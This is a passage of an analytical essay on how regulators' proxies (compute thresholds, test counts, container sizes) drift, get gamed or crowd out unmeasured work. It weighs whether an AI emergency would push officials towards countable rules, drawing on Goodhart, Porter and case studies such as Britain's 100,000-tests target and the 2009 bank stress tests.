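Technology can also develop in a direction that lawmakers didn't expect. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress allowed people to copy music at home but put a royalty on digital recording equipment. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common, and the Act's definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Less than six years later, the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from a computer, made the law obsolete. A federal appeals court found that the Act did not apply to the Rio. The judges acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any device could avoid the Act by passing the music through a computer first, but they thought the wording was clear.

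Schauer suggests a reason courts may find it harder to fix a rule that covers too little than one that covers too much. A restaurant that admits a guide dog despite a "no dogs" sign is only narrowing its rule, but an official who uses the same sign to keep out bears and pigs is claiming a power nobody gave him. Schauer adds that the difference depends partly on how much one fears officials wrongly using their power compared with wrongly failing to use it.

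The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 used much broader wording, prohibiting the distribution of any "technology, product, service, device" or part designed mainly to break copy protection. One of its architects had physical "black boxes" in mind, but pirates used free software, and courts applied the ban to the software and even to links to it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats this as a failure because Congress had not foreseen the conflict with free speech. That conflict is a real problem, but the law could still be used against the new piracy tools, whereas the narrower 1992 law was useless against the new recorders. Drafters who don't know how a technology will develop have to risk making a law either too broad or too narrow.

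Gaming a proxy means exploiting the difference between the proxy and its purpose. In the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then planned a system that would send a missile along an orbital path and bring it down on its target before it completed a full circle. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that only a complete trip around the planet counts as an orbit, so the system complied with the treaty while avoiding the American early-warning network. The United States eventually extended its warning systems, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that named such missiles. Despite the loophole, the treaty was still useful because it prohibited weapons in permanent orbit. The paper later lists the treaty among rules that were well specified at first, which is hard to reconcile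 with a loophole that became clear shortly afterwards.

The Soviet system complied with the rules as written, but Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) recounts how the company's engineers wrote software that recognised a test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Nvidia's redesign of its chips to fit under American export limits was closer to the Soviet case.

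Some proxies are easier to game than others. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a regulator that fines factories for broken windows because owners who neglect their windows tend to neglect safety too. The connection might be quite reliable until the fines begin. Then an owner can replace the glass and leave the machines as dangerous as before, since the windows never affected the machines. A limit on the number of injuries would be harder to game this way because dangerous machines cause injuries, though an owner might hide some injuries.

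### Work that nobody measures

A proxy can do harm even if everyone is honest and the measurements are accurate. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, but opponents thought teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

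The two economists' model can be put in simple algebra. A teacher spends *m* hours on skills that the test measures and *u* hours on everything else. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *a* for each measured hour's worth of results. The teacher finds the two kinds of work equally tiring, so the personal cost C depends only on total hours:

teacher's payoff = wage + a × m − C(m + u)

If the teacher moves one hour from *u* to *m*, total hours and C stay the same but pay goes up by *a*. With any positive bonus, the teacher will therefore spend all their time on test preparation. If the bonus is zero, the teacher doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will do what the school asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, which is realistic for most teachers. They prove that if the job has no value without the unmeasured work, the best contract has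 no bonus.

In less extreme cases, extra measured work displaces only part of the unmeasured work. Let *k* be the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If the measurements are perfectly accurate, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to:

a = value of a measured hour − k × value of an unmeasured hour

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an extra measured hour is worth 3 and an extra unmeasured hour is worth 5. If *k* is 0.2, the best bonus is 2. If *k* is 0.6, the best bonus is zero, and above 0.6 the school would do better to discourage test preparation. But if practising basic skills makes it easier to teach clear thinking, *k* is negative and the bonus should be more than 3. A test affects the teacher's choices only when something depends on the result, so the model is not an argument against testing children.

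Fines differ from wages, but they could cause a similar problem in AI regulation. If a law punishes late reports and failures on a fixed list of tests, and a developer assigns its best safety engineers to this work, they might have less time to investigate strange behaviour that isn't on any list. How much this matters depends on *k*, which nobody has measured for AI developers. A threshold that only decides which companies a law covers should cause less of this problem. Companies may be tempted to stay just below the threshold, but it doesn't reward them for doing more of the measured work.

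Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other results could help reduce the problem. A worker who owns the equipment has a reason to look after it, so an employer can safely pay that worker more for output. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why people who run fast-food franchises keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually get no incentive pay. By analogy, a developer that had to pay for the accidents its models caused would have more reason to keep doing the unmeasured work. They also find it best to give easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI company could have one team handle the required reports and another look for problems.

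### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

Goodhart's law began as a claim about monetary policy, though people now often cite it whenever a number misleads someone. Charles Goodhart published *Problems of monetary management* (1975) while an adviser at the Bank of England. Economists at the Bank had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money, incomes and interest rates, which encouraged the authorities to drop their ceilings on bank lending in 1971. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for the broad measure of money. Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern that held in the past is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018).

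The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is much broader than the original. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, thinks this difference matters because some measures remain good when they are targeted. A thermostat targets the temperature it measures, and temperature remains a good measure. The people running a campaign against smallpox can judge it by the number of infections. Davies reads Goodhart as warning about proxies for the internal state of a complicated system that nobody can observe directly, and takes the lesson to be that people should target what they actually care about.

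This is good advice where it can be followed. An AI regulator could count power cuts or hospital breakdowns directly, although only after they had happened. It could not count alignment, which has no agreed unit. Direct counts can also be gamed, since a health official whose job depended on the number of smallpox cases might leave some out. Davies accepts that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described.

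Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a government relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell's examples included police forces under pressure to solve more crimes. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed.

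Campbell's law covers both gaming and the shift of effort to measured work. Goodhart's law also covers gaming, as well as cases where people destroy a statistical relationship without trying to fool anyone. Goodhart thought much of the trouble in the 1970s came from banks competing harder for deposits once the controls had ended. Neither law explains a proxy that fits poorly from the start, as in Nevada, or one that would have drifted anyway. For example, computers would have outgrown the 1991 export limit even if nobody had wanted to evade it.

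How pessimistic to be about a measurable proxy depends partly on what it measures. Gasser and colleagues argue that every metric becomes less reliable under enough pressure, and that AI makes this worse because developers can feed test results straight back into training. That may well be right for tests of behaviour, but it is less clear that it applies equally to counts of buildings or chips, which are expensive to disguise.

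### Four remedies

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, stating a rule's purpose, reviewing rules regularly and updating them quickly. All four are sensible, but the article's own cases show their limits.

The article's example of a law without proxies is the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law, which simply prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. But the courts that apply the Act have since added proxies. Schauer and Zeckhauser note that companies that fix prices are guilty even if their agreement did not restrain trade. If that is typical, a law that states only its goal may leave officials or judges to choose the measure later. This can still be worthwhile, because they will know more by then, but companies won't know the rule in advance.

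A stated purpose reminds officials that the number is a proxy, and it can help courts interpret unclear words. The article concedes that there is little evidence on how well such clauses work. One might have helped in Nevada, where a judge could have decided that a car with automatic braking wasn't what the legislature meant by a driverless one. A purpose clause seems less likely to have helped with the 1992 recording law, whose text explicitly excluded computer drives. Such clauses can also make rules harder to apply, since a speed limit that judges must interpret in light of "safe driving" loses some of the simplicity that made it useful.

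Regular review is the obvious remedy for drift, but American agencies often treat it as a box-ticking exercise, although it often works well in other countries. A useful review would also have to look in the right place. In the invented example, the office had 20 flagged models both before and after the link weakened, and studying those files would never reveal how many dangerous models it had missed. It would have to examine some of the 80 that the rule left alone. If inspectors could recognise a dangerous model on close examination, a random sample of 20 from those 80 would include at least one about 77 percent of the time with the weaker link:

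1 − (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) ÷ (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ≈ 0.77

With the close link, the figure would be 25 percent, so a single sample could be a useful warning but not proof that the proxy had failed.

Gasser and colleagues propose that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone shows that it still works. They also recommend several separate measures instead of one combined score, which would make gaming harder. An expiry date forces a decision, but if a law has one, a deadlocked legislature could let a useful rule lapse along with a bad one.

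Quick updating is the remedy most relevant to an emergency. American agencies normally have to propose a rule, take comments and then wait 30 days after publishing the final version. They can sometimes avoid this delay by claiming good cause or by issuing a rule that takes effect at once and taking comments later, though courts may object. But speed only helps if officials fix what is wrong with the measure. The government raised its supercomputer limit three times in 2000 alone, and each time it kept a unit of measurement that clusters had already made meaningless.

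*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the assumption that fast technological change calls for equally fast lawmaking as "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong". The Nevada law lends this view some support. Outside readers found the mistake soon after the law passed, so they might well have found it beforehand if the legislature had given them a draft and a few weeks to read it. An agency that skips the comment period to fix a rule quickly also loses one of its easiest ways to find errors in the new wording.

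Nobody knows how often these failures happen. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls its cases representative, but they were chosen because they failed, as were Scott's forests and villages, and the paper doesn't compare them in detail with rules outside emerging technology. A speed limit or a minimum driving age can work tolerably for decades without anyone writing an article about it. AI changes much faster than driving, so a threshold for AI models will probably need replacing much sooner, but the historical cases don't show how soon.

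## Why an emergency might favour what can be counted

Lawmakers who have years to write an AI law can compare several proxies and drop a bad one. A government that has just seen an AI system shut down a power grid might want an order out by the end of the week. Scott's work suggests an argument that haste would make officials rely even more on what they can count:

1. Officials act on what they can observe.
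2. An emergency leaves them no time to build new measures.
3. Whatever they demand of companies has to be easy to state, check and defend.
4. Counts of chips, operations or models meet these needs best.
5. What the counts leave out, mainly alignment and deployment context, matters more.
6. So emergency rules will aim at the wrong thing.

Premises 1 to 3 are about officials and would apply equally to a flood or a bank run, while premises 4 and 5 are about AI. Even if all five are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a count can be a good guide to something it doesn't measure. In the invented example of 100 models, the size rule caught nine of the ten dangerous ones without measuring danger. The argument also has to assume that the counts available in an emergency are poor guides to what matters.

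### What officials act on

Premise 1 is almost true by definition if "observe" includes reading a newspaper. A minister who bans a model after seeing photographs of a dark hospital has acted on an observation. The premise explains a preference for counts only if it means that officials act on what they can record and compare, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Britain's Labour government set numerical targets for its asylum system between 2000 and 2010. Boswell, in *Targets in public policy*, argues that the early targets, which measured administrative processes, largely failed as political signals, so senior politicians invented simpler ones. She suggests that in a field like immigration, anecdotes and dramatic events may shape people's view of a problem more than figures do. An AI emergency would almost certainly begin with a dramatic event, and officials might well focus on the model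 or company involved instead of a number.

### Measures prepared beforehand

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how long officials have. Nobody could develop and check a new test of alignment in three days, but in three months a government could bring in outside evaluators, demand a developer's logs and inspect the systems that the developer's customers had connected to the model. A crisis can also bring new money and legal powers for this work, as the financial crisis did for the stress tests that American regulators ran on large banks in 2009. It is more plausible that officials have to rely on existing measures during the first few days or weeks.

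This weaker premise isn't in itself a reason to prefer counts, because a government could also prepare by training inspectors or by arranging for evaluators to examine any model within 48 hours of an incident. Counts have an advantage because chip makers already keep sales records and some laws already contain compute thresholds. That advantage could shrink if someone prepared ways to assess behaviour and use before the next emergency.

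A legal category is also prepared in advance, and it may require no measurement. Suppose a law already lets a minister restrict exports of certain goods or give orders to operators of "critical infrastructure". The minister's lawyers would only need to argue that a model or data centre falls within the definition, which they could do overnight. The definition might fit badly, since its drafters were probably thinking of something else.

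### Numbers as a defence against distrust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter gave an influential explanation of why officials want numbers. *The Greatest Number*, an interview in which Porter and Florin discuss his work, explains that accountants and public engineers would often have preferred to use their expertise flexibly and make exceptions. They accepted rigid calculation because sceptical outsiders criticised them and they lacked the credibility to depart from the rules. The ideal was a number that any two experts would reach separately, whatever their politics. Porter rejects the idea that administrators simply copied the natural sciences.

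Porter's best-known American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which planned dams and other water projects. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of the book, describes how people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone. Around 1940, utility companies and railroads began to attack the figures. The Corps also fought bitterly with the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation. The agencies tried to agree on a common way to add up costs and benefits, and when negotiation failed, they tried to justify their methods with economic theory. Distrust thus led to standard rules for calculating numbers that the Corps was already producing.

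Porter's thesis suggests that weak officials will depend on counts more than strong ones. A new AI agency facing companies with better engineers and more lawyers would resemble the Army Corps of Engineers in 1940, and would have good reason to want a published threshold that a judge could check. A popular president in the week after an attack is much less constrained, and judges may hesitate to interfere, so an emergency could make numbers less necessary. The Corps's methods also developed over decades, so distrust is unlikely to produce a new standard within weeks, though it might lead officials to adopt one that already exists.

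How much regulators rely on counts also depends on the country. *In Numbers We Trust*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Porter's book, contrasts a closed and informal British style of regulation with an American style that is open, quantitative and adversarial. This difference would make counts more likely in an American AI emergency than in a British one. The review blames the "mad cow" epidemic largely on government complacency, including a failure to set up a database of affected cattle and herds, so it doesn't treat the British style as safer.

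Porter also sees a case for rules. In the interview, he warns against idealising a welfare system in which a few people hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. They may respond to the suffering of people close to them, and claimants whom they see as different will lose out. AI regulators with wide discretion might similarly go easy on a company whose staff they know.

In *Revenge of the Humdrum*, Porter (2020) calls the official enslaved by rules "an idealization or even a myth". Administrators typically keep some discretion, including over what their numbers mean. A number cited in an emergency order may therefore have had little to do with the decision.

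### Fear of blame

Officials might also want an easily defended rule to protect themselves. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about "defensive" decisions, in which a manager picks an option that is worse for the organisation but safer for the manager. On average, 2.5 of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. About 80 percent admitted to at least one, and 17 percent said at least half were defensive. The true figures may be higher, since people tend to underreport such behaviour and managers with something to hide may not have forwarded the survey invitation to their staff.

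The researchers identified a team's reaction to failure, especially whether it looks for someone to blame, as a major cause of defensive decisions. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) supported this in a later experiment, *Coping with uncertainty*, which gave 315 managers hypothetical scenarios. They found more defensive decisions when people felt unsafe admitting mistakes and their leader also lacked authenticity. An authentic leader made up for the lack of safety. Few governments would find it easy to create a forgiving atmosphere after a disaster.

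Neither study shows that frightened officials choose numbers. The 2018 paper opens with managers who hire consultants to endorse a decision they have already made, so that they have someone to blame if it fails. After an AI disaster, an official could similarly guard against blame by consulting an expert panel, copying another country's rule or ordering every large system to stop. A total halt might be very expensive, but nobody could accuse the official of doing too little.

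Numbers can also attract blame. Boswell found that ambitious asylum targets put British ministers at risk of failing visibly, while meeting a target brought them no political reward. In spring 2020, British officials presented COVID-19 deaths at daily press briefings and compared them with deaths in other countries. *Counting the dead and making the dead count* describes how such figures became a way of holding the government to account. A minister who mainly wants to avoid blame might prefer a vague order whose success nobody can measure.

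Governments still set targets, and Boswell thinks the immediate political gain from announcing one will continue to outweigh the later risk. A crisis makes that gain more tempting, but it seems not to last. Boswell (2018), in *Performance measurement and the production of trust*, concludes that British targets failed to produce trust among voters or between politicians and their officials. Premise 3 may therefore describe officials' hopes for numbers more accurately than it describes the effects of using them.

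This evidence applies less well to compute thresholds than to targets. If a government promises to halve the number of AI incidents, everyone can see whether it succeeds. A compute threshold only determines which companies must follow the rule, so the government can't fail to meet it.

### Numbers against words

Psychology gives some support to premise 4. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. In one, participants chose between a cheaper hotel and a better-rated one. When the ratings appeared as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, 51.6 percent chose the better-rated hotel. When the prices were numbers and the ratings were stars, 33.0 percent did.

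Another experiment shows that the bias comes from mixing the two formats. Participants chose which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay at the company. The table gives the share who chose the engineer more likely to advance.

| How the information appeared | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both qualities in numbers | 27.9% |
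| Both qualities in words | 32.7% |
| Only advancement in numbers | 44.2% |
| Only staying in numbers | 21.8% |

A briefing would similarly mix numbers and words if it gave a model's training compute as a figure and described its behaviour in a paragraph. Adding a score for behaviour might reduce the bias towards compute, but an unreliable score could do more harm than good.

Numbers can lose this influence when they are hard to interpret. In one study, people chose between two proposals for a park. When benefits were given as numbers, 84.1 percent preferred the proposal with the greater benefit, compared with 75.0 percent when efficiency was given as numbers. When the researchers replaced easy scores such as 75/100 with awkward equivalents such as 51/68, the figures became 72.7 and 78.4 percent, so presenting an attribute as a number no longer gave it an advantage. Few ministers have a sense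 of how much 10²⁶ operations is, so a compute figure may influence them less than a number of chips. They can still easily see whether a model is above or below a threshold.

The effect was largest, at 30 percentage points, when a nationally representative sample of 602 Americans chose which of two charities would receive a donation. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, while actual mathematical skill made no clear difference. An agency's technical staff might therefore be more prone to the bias than its lawyers. But the bias can cost little. In a hiring task with real money, participants earned only 6 percent less when the number described the less useful of two tests.

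The experiments tested individuals making small choices, whereas an emergency order goes through ministers, lawyers and advisers who may argue about it. They also did not test whether a deadline makes the bias worse. The bias persisted when the researchers made people wait ten seconds to encourage careful thought, so it can occur without haste.

### What haste does to attention

If the argument is right about emergencies in particular, time pressure should push people towards whatever is counted. Experiments find that time pressure changes which information people use, but the effect is less simple than that.

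In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) asked people to predict which of two countries would have the higher GDP from seven economic statistics. One group had to use tallying, which means counting how many statistics favour each country. The other had to use take-the-best, which means following the most important statistic and looking at the next one only if there is a tie. Everyone practised, then answered some questions at their own pace and others within two seconds.

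In the first experiment, with 179 people in the analysis, coloured ticks and crosses marked the better country on each statistic, and the order of the statistics changed every time. The deadline hardly hurt tallying, but take-the-best stopped working because people had to search for the right line. In the second, with 173 people, the statistics stayed in order of importance and words replaced the coloured symbols, and take-the-best worked much better under the deadline. The combined effect of method and deadline was very large in both experiments, with an η² of 0.65 in the first and 0.44 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1 where psychologists usually call anything above 0.14 large.

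The researchers told participants which method to use, so the results show what people can do in a hurry, not which method they would choose. Still, they suggest the layout of a briefing could matter a great deal. A hurried official may find the most important fact about a model if it is at the top of the page, even if it is not a number, but may fall back on counting ticks if that fact is in an appendix.

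Other experiments find that time pressure narrows attention. In *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, people with little time relied mainly on one feature, and with more time they also used the less informative ones. They apparently focused on the most useful feature when time was short, which is sensible. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, reports research by Lindner and Rose in which people chose between earlier and later payments. Under time pressure, they paid relatively more attention to the size of the payments than to their timing. Size and timing are both normally given as numbers, so being countable can't explain the shift.

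Haste can also increase the influence of wording. People tend to avoid risk when a choice is described as a gain and accept it when the same choice is described as a loss. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* found that this difference grew under time pressure, and eye-tracking showed that people searched less of the available information. In an emergency, whether advisers talk about hospitals saved or hospitals lost might matter more than whether they have a chip count.

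Haste makes people use less information, but this research doesn't show that they keep the numbers and drop the rest. Laboratory deadlines of a few seconds are also very different from a week of meetings. A more direct test would repeat the hotel experiment with government officials and give half of them a tight deadline. If the 18.6-point gap were larger under the deadline, that would be evidence for the argument.

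### Orders that need no count

Emergency powers are a serious problem for premise 4 because they usually widen an official's discretion, and an official with enough discretion can simply name a company or a model. "Switch off this model" is easier to state than any compute limit, and often easier to check. An order about one company's models, like the June 2026 order on Anthropic's, doesn't need a threshold to identify its target.

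Counts are more useful when officials can't name everyone they want to cover. An official can list a dozen companies that could have built the dangerous system, but a list will miss many people if thousands could have built it or if people have already copied the model onto their own machines. A compute threshold legally applies even to a developer nobody has heard of, although it may be hard to enforce.

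A count may also be easier to defend later. A company named in an order can complain that officials singled it out while leaving alone a rival with a similar model. Officials who used a threshold can reply that the same rule applied to everyone. The three needs in premise 3 can therefore conflict, because a name is easiest to state but a number is sometimes easiest to defend.

### When a crude count is worth having

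Premise 5 could be true and a count could still be the right choice if waiting for something better is costly. Return to the 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and the size rule that catches 9 dangerous models and 11 harmless ones. Suppose a perfect test would take *T* weeks to build. Let *m* be the weekly cost of leaving a dangerous model unregulated and *h* the weekly cost of regulating a harmless one. Over a year, the two options cost:

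- size rule for the whole year: 52 × (m + 11h)
- no rule until the test is ready: T × 10m

If *m* is ten times *h*, the size rule is better whenever the test would take more than about 11 weeks. That threshold rises to about 34 weeks if the link between size and danger is the weaker one, where the rule catches only 5 dangerous models. If size has nothing to do with danger, the threshold is about 51 weeks, and the government might as well wait for the test.

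Officials could also adopt the size rule at once and replace it when the test is ready, for a total loss of T × (m + 11h). That is smaller than the loss from waiting, for any value of *T*, as long as *m* is more than about 1.2 times *h*. On these numbers, the main danger is that the crude rule is never replaced. Once the crisis has passed, ministers may lose interest in paying for the test, and companies that have arranged their business around the threshold may lobby to keep it. An expiry date would make the rule harder to keep.

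The example leaves out the harm that false reassurance can do. If a size rule makes the public think the problem is solved, the better test may take longer to build or never get built. The argument for acting quickly also depends on some link between the count and the danger, and officials in an emergency may not know how strong that link is.

### Three predictions

Under pressure, governments might rely on counts, categories already in law, or official discretion. The original argument, strengthened by Porter's account of distrust, suggests they would use counts. Premise 2 suggests they would use existing legal categories, since an old definition is available before any new measure. The growth of emergency powers suggests they would use discretion. Governments can use all three in the same crisis, but each leaves different evidence.

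| | (a) Counts | (b) Categories already in law | (c) Official discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides which systems the order covers | A number, such as training compute | A definition written before the crisis | An official's judgement |
| If two officials applied it separately | They would nearly always agree | They would agree except on disputed wording | They might well disagree |
| When it is most likely | Distrusted officials have to cover many companies | An existing law stretches to fit | Strong officials can name their target |

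A useful test of (a) is whether changing the number, for example by doubling the threshold, would change who has to comply. If so, the rule depends at least partly on the number. The number makes no difference if the order names a company and would cover it anyway. Figures that ministers announce at a press conference don't support (a) unless the rule depends on them.

A compute threshold that was in law before the crisis fits both (a) and (b). Separating them requires cases where the law offered a category without a number and officials also had a usable count that was not in any law. If officials chose the count, that supports (a), and if they stretched the old category, that supports (b). An order that lets officials grant exemptions at their discretion belongs at least partly under (c), even if it begins with a threshold.

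Officials might name a company first and adopt a threshold months later, after rivals and courts had challenged them. That sequence would fit Porter's account of the Corps well, but it would weaken the claim that haste itself leads to counting.

Anyone running this test should choose the emergencies before looking at the rules, for example by taking every binding order issued in the three months after each shock. Otherwise, they could easily collect cases of foolish counting and repeat the problem Laitin found in Scott's book. They should also check separately what each order targeted, because a minister with complete discretion could ignore how customers use a model, and a rule with a compute threshold could still require developers to test the model's behaviour.

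## What emergency rules outside AI have counted

Five well-known cases from medicine, aviation and banking show what can happen when governments count under pressure. The cases are famous partly because of their numbers, so they don't show how often this happens. But enough time has passed to compare what officials counted with what they wanted. Two of the five, the limits on bank borrowing and the size threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act, took about two years to agree, so they are emergency rules only in a loose sense.

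### Britain's 100,000 tests a day

Public Health England, the national public health agency, had a working COVID-19 test in January 2020, but its laboratories could not process nearly enough samples. On 16 March it stopped trying to trace every case in the community, according to the National Audit Office's *The government’s approach to test and trace in England* (2020). Matt Hancock, the health secretary, took charge of testing the next day, and on 2 April he promised 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month. The country was then doing about 10,000 a day, according to BBC News' *Coronavirus*.

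The government gave different versions of its promise. Hancock spoke of tests, but later that day the prime minister's office promised to test 100,000 *people*, which is harder because some patients need more than one test. Full Fact (2020), a fact-checking charity, points to a government document of 4 April in which the target clearly referred to tests conducted.

On 1 May Hancock announced that the programme had reached 122,347 tests the day before. Full Fact's *Has the government really hit 100,000 tests a day* (2020) reports that a third of these were kits the programme had sent out, whether or not anyone had used them. It had sent 27,497 to people's homes and 12,872 to hospitals and other sites. Without these kits the total was 81,978, and the number of people tested was 73,191. An official explained that the programme counted kits as soon as they left its control.

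The Health Service Journal reported that the department's most senior civil servant had approved this as a change of method. Hancock said he did not recognise the claim, but PoliticsHome found confirmation on the department's website that the total now included kits in transit. By 4 May the daily figure was below 80,000 (Horti, 2020, *Daily coronavirus tests dips below 80,000, well short of government target*). The Independent reported that Hancock later told the public inquiry into the pandemic that he had hit the target on every possible way of counting. The figures for 30 April don't support him, though they do show that testing had grown about eightfold in four weeks even without the posted kits.

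David Norgrove, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, wrote to Hancock on 11 May to ask whether the target referred to testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested (Norgrove, 2020). He also warned that a single national total could hide useful detail, such as how much testing each area was getting. In a second letter, on 2 June, he wrote that the aim seemed to be to show "the largest possible number of tests, even at the expense of understanding".

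By then the government had a new target of 200,000 a day, which Hancock (2020) defined as the number of tests laboratories *could* carry out. Officials would ask each laboratory for its figure every day. This ended the ambiguity but took the target further from its purpose, since a laboratory can have capacity without testing anyone. The National Audit Office found that from May to the autumn the service carried out, on average, 68 percent of the tests it reported being able to do. At times it rationed tests below its stated maximum, so some people who needed one went without.

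The purpose was to find infected people and persuade them and their contacts to stay at home. In a further reply, Hancock (2020) promised weekly figures on speed and outcomes as well as volume, and these were much less flattering. In June the service returned 93 percent of results from in-person community tests within 24 hours, but by mid-October only 14 percent. The government's scientific advisers had said that it needed to reach at least 80 percent of close contacts. It reached 66 percent of those it had identified. Surveys suggested that between 10 and 59 percent of contacts complied with a request to isolate, so even on the most hopeful survey fewer than two in five of the identified contacts did what the system was for:

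0.66 × 0.59 ≈ 0.39

Hancock defended the target in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). He said it had to be simple and bold so that everyone knew what they were aiming for, and that growth in testing removed many of the problems caused by having too few tests. The shortage was real. On 14 April 2020 the chief medical officer advised testing everyone before admission to a care home, and a senior official replied within hours that the existing teams lacked the capacity. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) also attributes the halt in community testing that March to a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity.

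Critics thought the number drew attention away from the question of whom to test. Allan Wilson, president of the Institute of Biomedical Science, told Full Fact that it was "a real distraction", and local public health directors complained to the auditors of an excessive focus on volume. The total also included antibody tests, which detect past infection. The virologist Deenan Pillay told the inquiry that these gave no useful information at the time, but Hancock replied that surveys of past infection needed them. Paul Nurse, who ran the Francis Crick Institute, thought his laboratory could have grown from 3,000 or 4,000 tests a day to 10,000. Ten laboratories with that capacity would have met the target, but Hancock said that the country needed 300,000 and that universities weren't built for mass production.

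The most serious accusation came from Dominic Cummings, formerly the prime minister's chief adviser. Merrick (2021) reported in The Independent that he told MPs officials were instructed to hold tests back so that Hancock could announce the total on television, and that the target delayed the test-and-trace system. This is one man's allegation, and Cummings had fallen out badly with Hancock. It is also hard to say how much of the growth in testing the target caused, because four large new laboratories opened in April and would have raised the number anyway.

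The gap between kits sent out and tests done became much wider with rapid home tests. The National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) reports that the service had distributed 691 million by May 2021, and that people had registered a result for 14 percent of them. Many people probably used a kit, saw a negative result and didn't report it, so the share of kits used is unknown.

### A hundred millilitres

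On the night of 9 August 2006, British police began arresting a group who planned to blow up airliners over the Atlantic with liquid explosives in soft-drink bottles. Airport X-ray machines could not distinguish these explosives from drinks. By the next morning, Britain had banned almost all hand luggage, and the United States had banned liquids and gels from the cabin, except for necessities such as medicine and baby milk.

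Neither order depended on a measurement. American officials set size limits almost seven weeks later, when they wanted to relax the ban. From 26 September, passengers could carry containers of up to three ounces, provided they all fitted into one clear bag of about a litre. The European Union adopted a similar limit of 100 millilitres, which took effect in November.

The sequence does not fit well with the idea that haste leads officials to count. In the first few hours they banned liquids as a whole category, which any guard could recognise but which included harmless bottles of water. Setting a measured limit took longer because someone had to work out how much liquid would be dangerous, but the resulting rule banned fewer harmless items.

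The limit is still a crude proxy. Screeners go by container size, so they will throw away a 200-millilitre tube with a little toothpaste left in it. Several attackers could each bring a full bag and combine the contents after security. Passengers mostly responded by buying small bottles, which was harmless. In March 2020 the Transportation Security Administration, which runs American airport screening, allowed 12-ounce bottles of hand sanitiser. Sanitiser was no safer than before, but the agency thought the risk of Covid-19 infection mattered more.

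The European regulation provided for a review every six months, and in 2007 the European Parliament called for the limit to be dropped unless new evidence justified it. The EU planned to end the limit in April 2013 but abandoned that date. Regulators were waiting for scanners that could identify a liquid inside a bag, and these were slow to arrive and expensive to install. London City and Teesside airports got them and dropped the limit in 2023, but the British government reimposed it at both in June 2024. In July 2025 Edinburgh and Birmingham began to allow containers of up to two litres. American airports were still applying the old limit that year, 19 years after the arrests.

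Reviewing the liquids limit every six months did little because its replacement didn't exist yet. The limit is also hard to evaluate, since nobody knows how many attackers it stopped. An airport that drops it takes a visible risk for some convenience, so officials who fear blame have a reason to keep it.

### Nineteen banks in 86 days

In early 2009, investors did not know which large American banks could survive the recession and no longer trusted the banks' published figures. On 10 February, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner announced that regulators would assess whether the banks could survive. The regulators published the results on 7 May, 86 days later.

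The regulators, led by the Federal Reserve, examined all 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held about two thirds of the assets in the American banking system. They wrote two scenarios for the economy. In the worse one, output fell by 3.3 percent in 2009 and unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010. Each bank estimated what it would lose on its mortgages, credit cards and other assets in both. More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts then challenged the estimates, compared them across banks and changed those they found too optimistic. In simplified form, the final calculation was:

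extra capital needed = capital required at the end of 2010 − (capital at the start + income before losses − estimated losses)

*Capital* here means, roughly, the shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

The Federal Reserve estimated that the 19 companies could lose about $600 billion over two years in the worse scenario. Ten of them needed more capital, $75 billion in total after allowing for asset sales and profits since the new year, and Bank of America needed $33.9 billion of that. Regulators normally keep such findings secret, but they published these bank by bank. By November nine of the ten had raised the money, but the car-loan company GMAC had to take it from the Treasury.

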